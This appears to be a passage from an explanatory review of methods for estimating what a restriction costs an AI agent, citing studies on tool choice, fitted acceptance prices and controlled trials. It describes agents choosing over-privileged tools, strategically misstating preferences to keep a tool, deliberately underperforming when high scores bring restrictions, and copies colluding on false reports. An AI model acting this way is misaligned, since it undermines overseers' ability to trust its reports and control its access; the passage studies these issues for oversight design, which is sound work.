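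For the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. By the study's estimates, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

Wang and colleagues cut off the office tasks after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose. A bigger problem was that some models favoured whichever option came first, and others whichever came second. In the experiment with questions, this bias was strong enough in six of the 20 models to decide about three quarters of choices between equally attractive options. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order and corrected for the bias statistically.

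None of these experiments involved a restriction, but an operator could adapt the first one. If an agent is indifferent between a list of 40 items without a tool and a list of 50 with it, losing the tool is as bad for the agent as ten extra items. The choice is informative only if the agent thinks it affects nothing else. An agent that thinks its choice will determine whether it keeps the tool next month may accept the longer list to make the tool look valuable.

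*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' stated general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, with their choices in specific scenarios, such as whether a car should swerve. The probability of following a given principle differed between the two settings by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so neither answer had consequences. Some scenarios also changed the stakes, for example to two deaths instead of one, which may well change a consistent agent's choice.

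Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred costs from models' medical decisions. They asked models how likely a patient was to be ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If we ignore deferral, a model that diagnoses illness whenever the probability is above 20% is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. An operator can infer only such ratios from choices, and only if the model acts on the probabilities it states. The models made fairly consistent decisions, but all struggled to describe the trade-offs they were making.

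The same method works in the project example, where A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. If a refusal leaves no time for another project, the agent should request A only when the chance of approval is above 90%. An operator who varied the approval rate and saw the agent switch at 90% could infer, without asking, that the agent loses a tenth of A's value when A is blocked.

### Reading off a price

Real models rarely switch at one exact point. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, define a model's price as the payment it accepts half the time. They offered payments from €0.10 to €1,000, recorded each yes or no, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers. With payments on a logarithmic scale, the curve for a payment *m* is

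$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln m - \ln m^{*})}}$$

where *k* sets how steep the curve is. At *m* = *m*\* the exponent is 0 and the probability is 1/2, so *m*\* is the price. If an agent accepted restriction X 20% of the time for a payment of 0.5 and 80% of the time for a payment of 2, its price would be 1, the restriction's true cost.

The models in the study were acting as assistants, and the payments were compensation for a *user's* inconvenience. These are some of their prices for a 60-minute wait:

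| Model | Original wording | User asks in the first person | Model reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 |

Small changes in wording often changed the price by a factor of two or more, and the narrow margin of error around each fitted price doesn't include this variation. Some models also turned down €1,000 even when they didn't have to wait for it. These are older models, and their prices for their own restrictions might be steadier, but an operator should test several wordings before relying on any price.

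### Demand for access is not need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that how often an agent chooses a tool can be a very poor guide to the tool's value to the agent. The study used 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three that had more access than the task required. Any of the six could complete the task. Six of the 11 models chose a high-access tool before trying all three ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

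These rates cover up to five turns, and the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. GPT-5.2 chose a high-access tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one failure in 13 scenarios, and after two failures in 35. Removing the high-access tools would have hindered the agents very little, since an ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. An operator who judged the agents' need for high-access tools by how often they used them would have concluded that removing them would be a serious hindrance.

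Part of the demand seems to come from agents not noticing how much access a tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool showing its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels lowered the rate of over-privileged selection by up to 19.3 percentage points, while an irrelevant label about response times did not lower it. The agents had no budget and were never charged these costs, so displaying a cost can influence an agent even when it isn't enforced. On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a high-access tool until every ordinary tool had failed once.

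### Running the agent with and without the restriction

The most direct check is to give the agent the same tasks with and without the restriction and compare the results. Parkinson and colleagues' experiment is a good model. They used the same scenarios and the same order of tools in every condition, and they recorded whether the agent finished the task, because a fall in risky choices could mean that it had given up. With their labels and an instruction to use the least access necessary, the share of scenarios completed without a high-access tool rose for seven of the eight models, in the best case from 18.8% to 51.1%.

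Small losses take many runs to detect. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks without a restriction and 75% with it, the operator needs a separate set of about 530 tasks for each condition to measure the difference with a 95% margin of error of 5 points. If the operator instead uses the same tasks in both conditions, and the restriction turns 7% of them from success to failure and 2% from failure to success, about 130 tasks are enough. The operator should also decide at random when the restriction applies, so that the agent can't trigger it only when it is already likely to fail.

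A trial doesn't rely on the agent's self-report, but it measures performance on the operator's task. If the operator scores projects A and B equally, blocking A appears to cause no loss, even though the agent loses 1 on its own objective. The two losses are the same only if the operator's score matches the agent's objective, and an operator who was sure of that would have less need to ask the agent about its loss. A short trial may also overstate the lasting loss, because the agent hasn't yet learned to use its fallbacks well.

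An agent that knows about the trial may underperform on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which models did worse on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to removal of the tested ability.

An agent can deliberately score below its ability but can't score above it except by luck, so its average score under a restriction is, luck aside, a lower bound on what it can achieve there. Suppose the call-budget agent deliberately scores only 6 with a cap of 2 calls. The operator knows the three jobs are worth 10 in total, so the cap causes a loss of at most 4. This bound is loose, since the true loss is 1, but it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

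### Asking another model

A separate model can estimate the loss from the agent's past behaviour. This removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate, but the loss is still hard to predict. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted another model's behaviour from its record slightly better than that model predicted its own, though neither did well. Yamin and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of an agent's choices, which usefully predicted how much changing the agent's priorities would improve its decisions. Either kind of estimator still needs information about the value of the agent's alternatives, and possibly only the agent has it.

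If several agents know something about one another, the operator can reward each for reports that are consistent with what the others say. Bergemann and colleagues show, as a theoretical benchmark, that this can support any outcome the agents are able to carry out, as long as different types of agent have different beliefs about the others and rewards can be as large as necessary. Honest reporting is one equilibrium of such a scheme, but there may be others in which the agents all give the same false answer, which is a particular worry when one agent is a copy of another.
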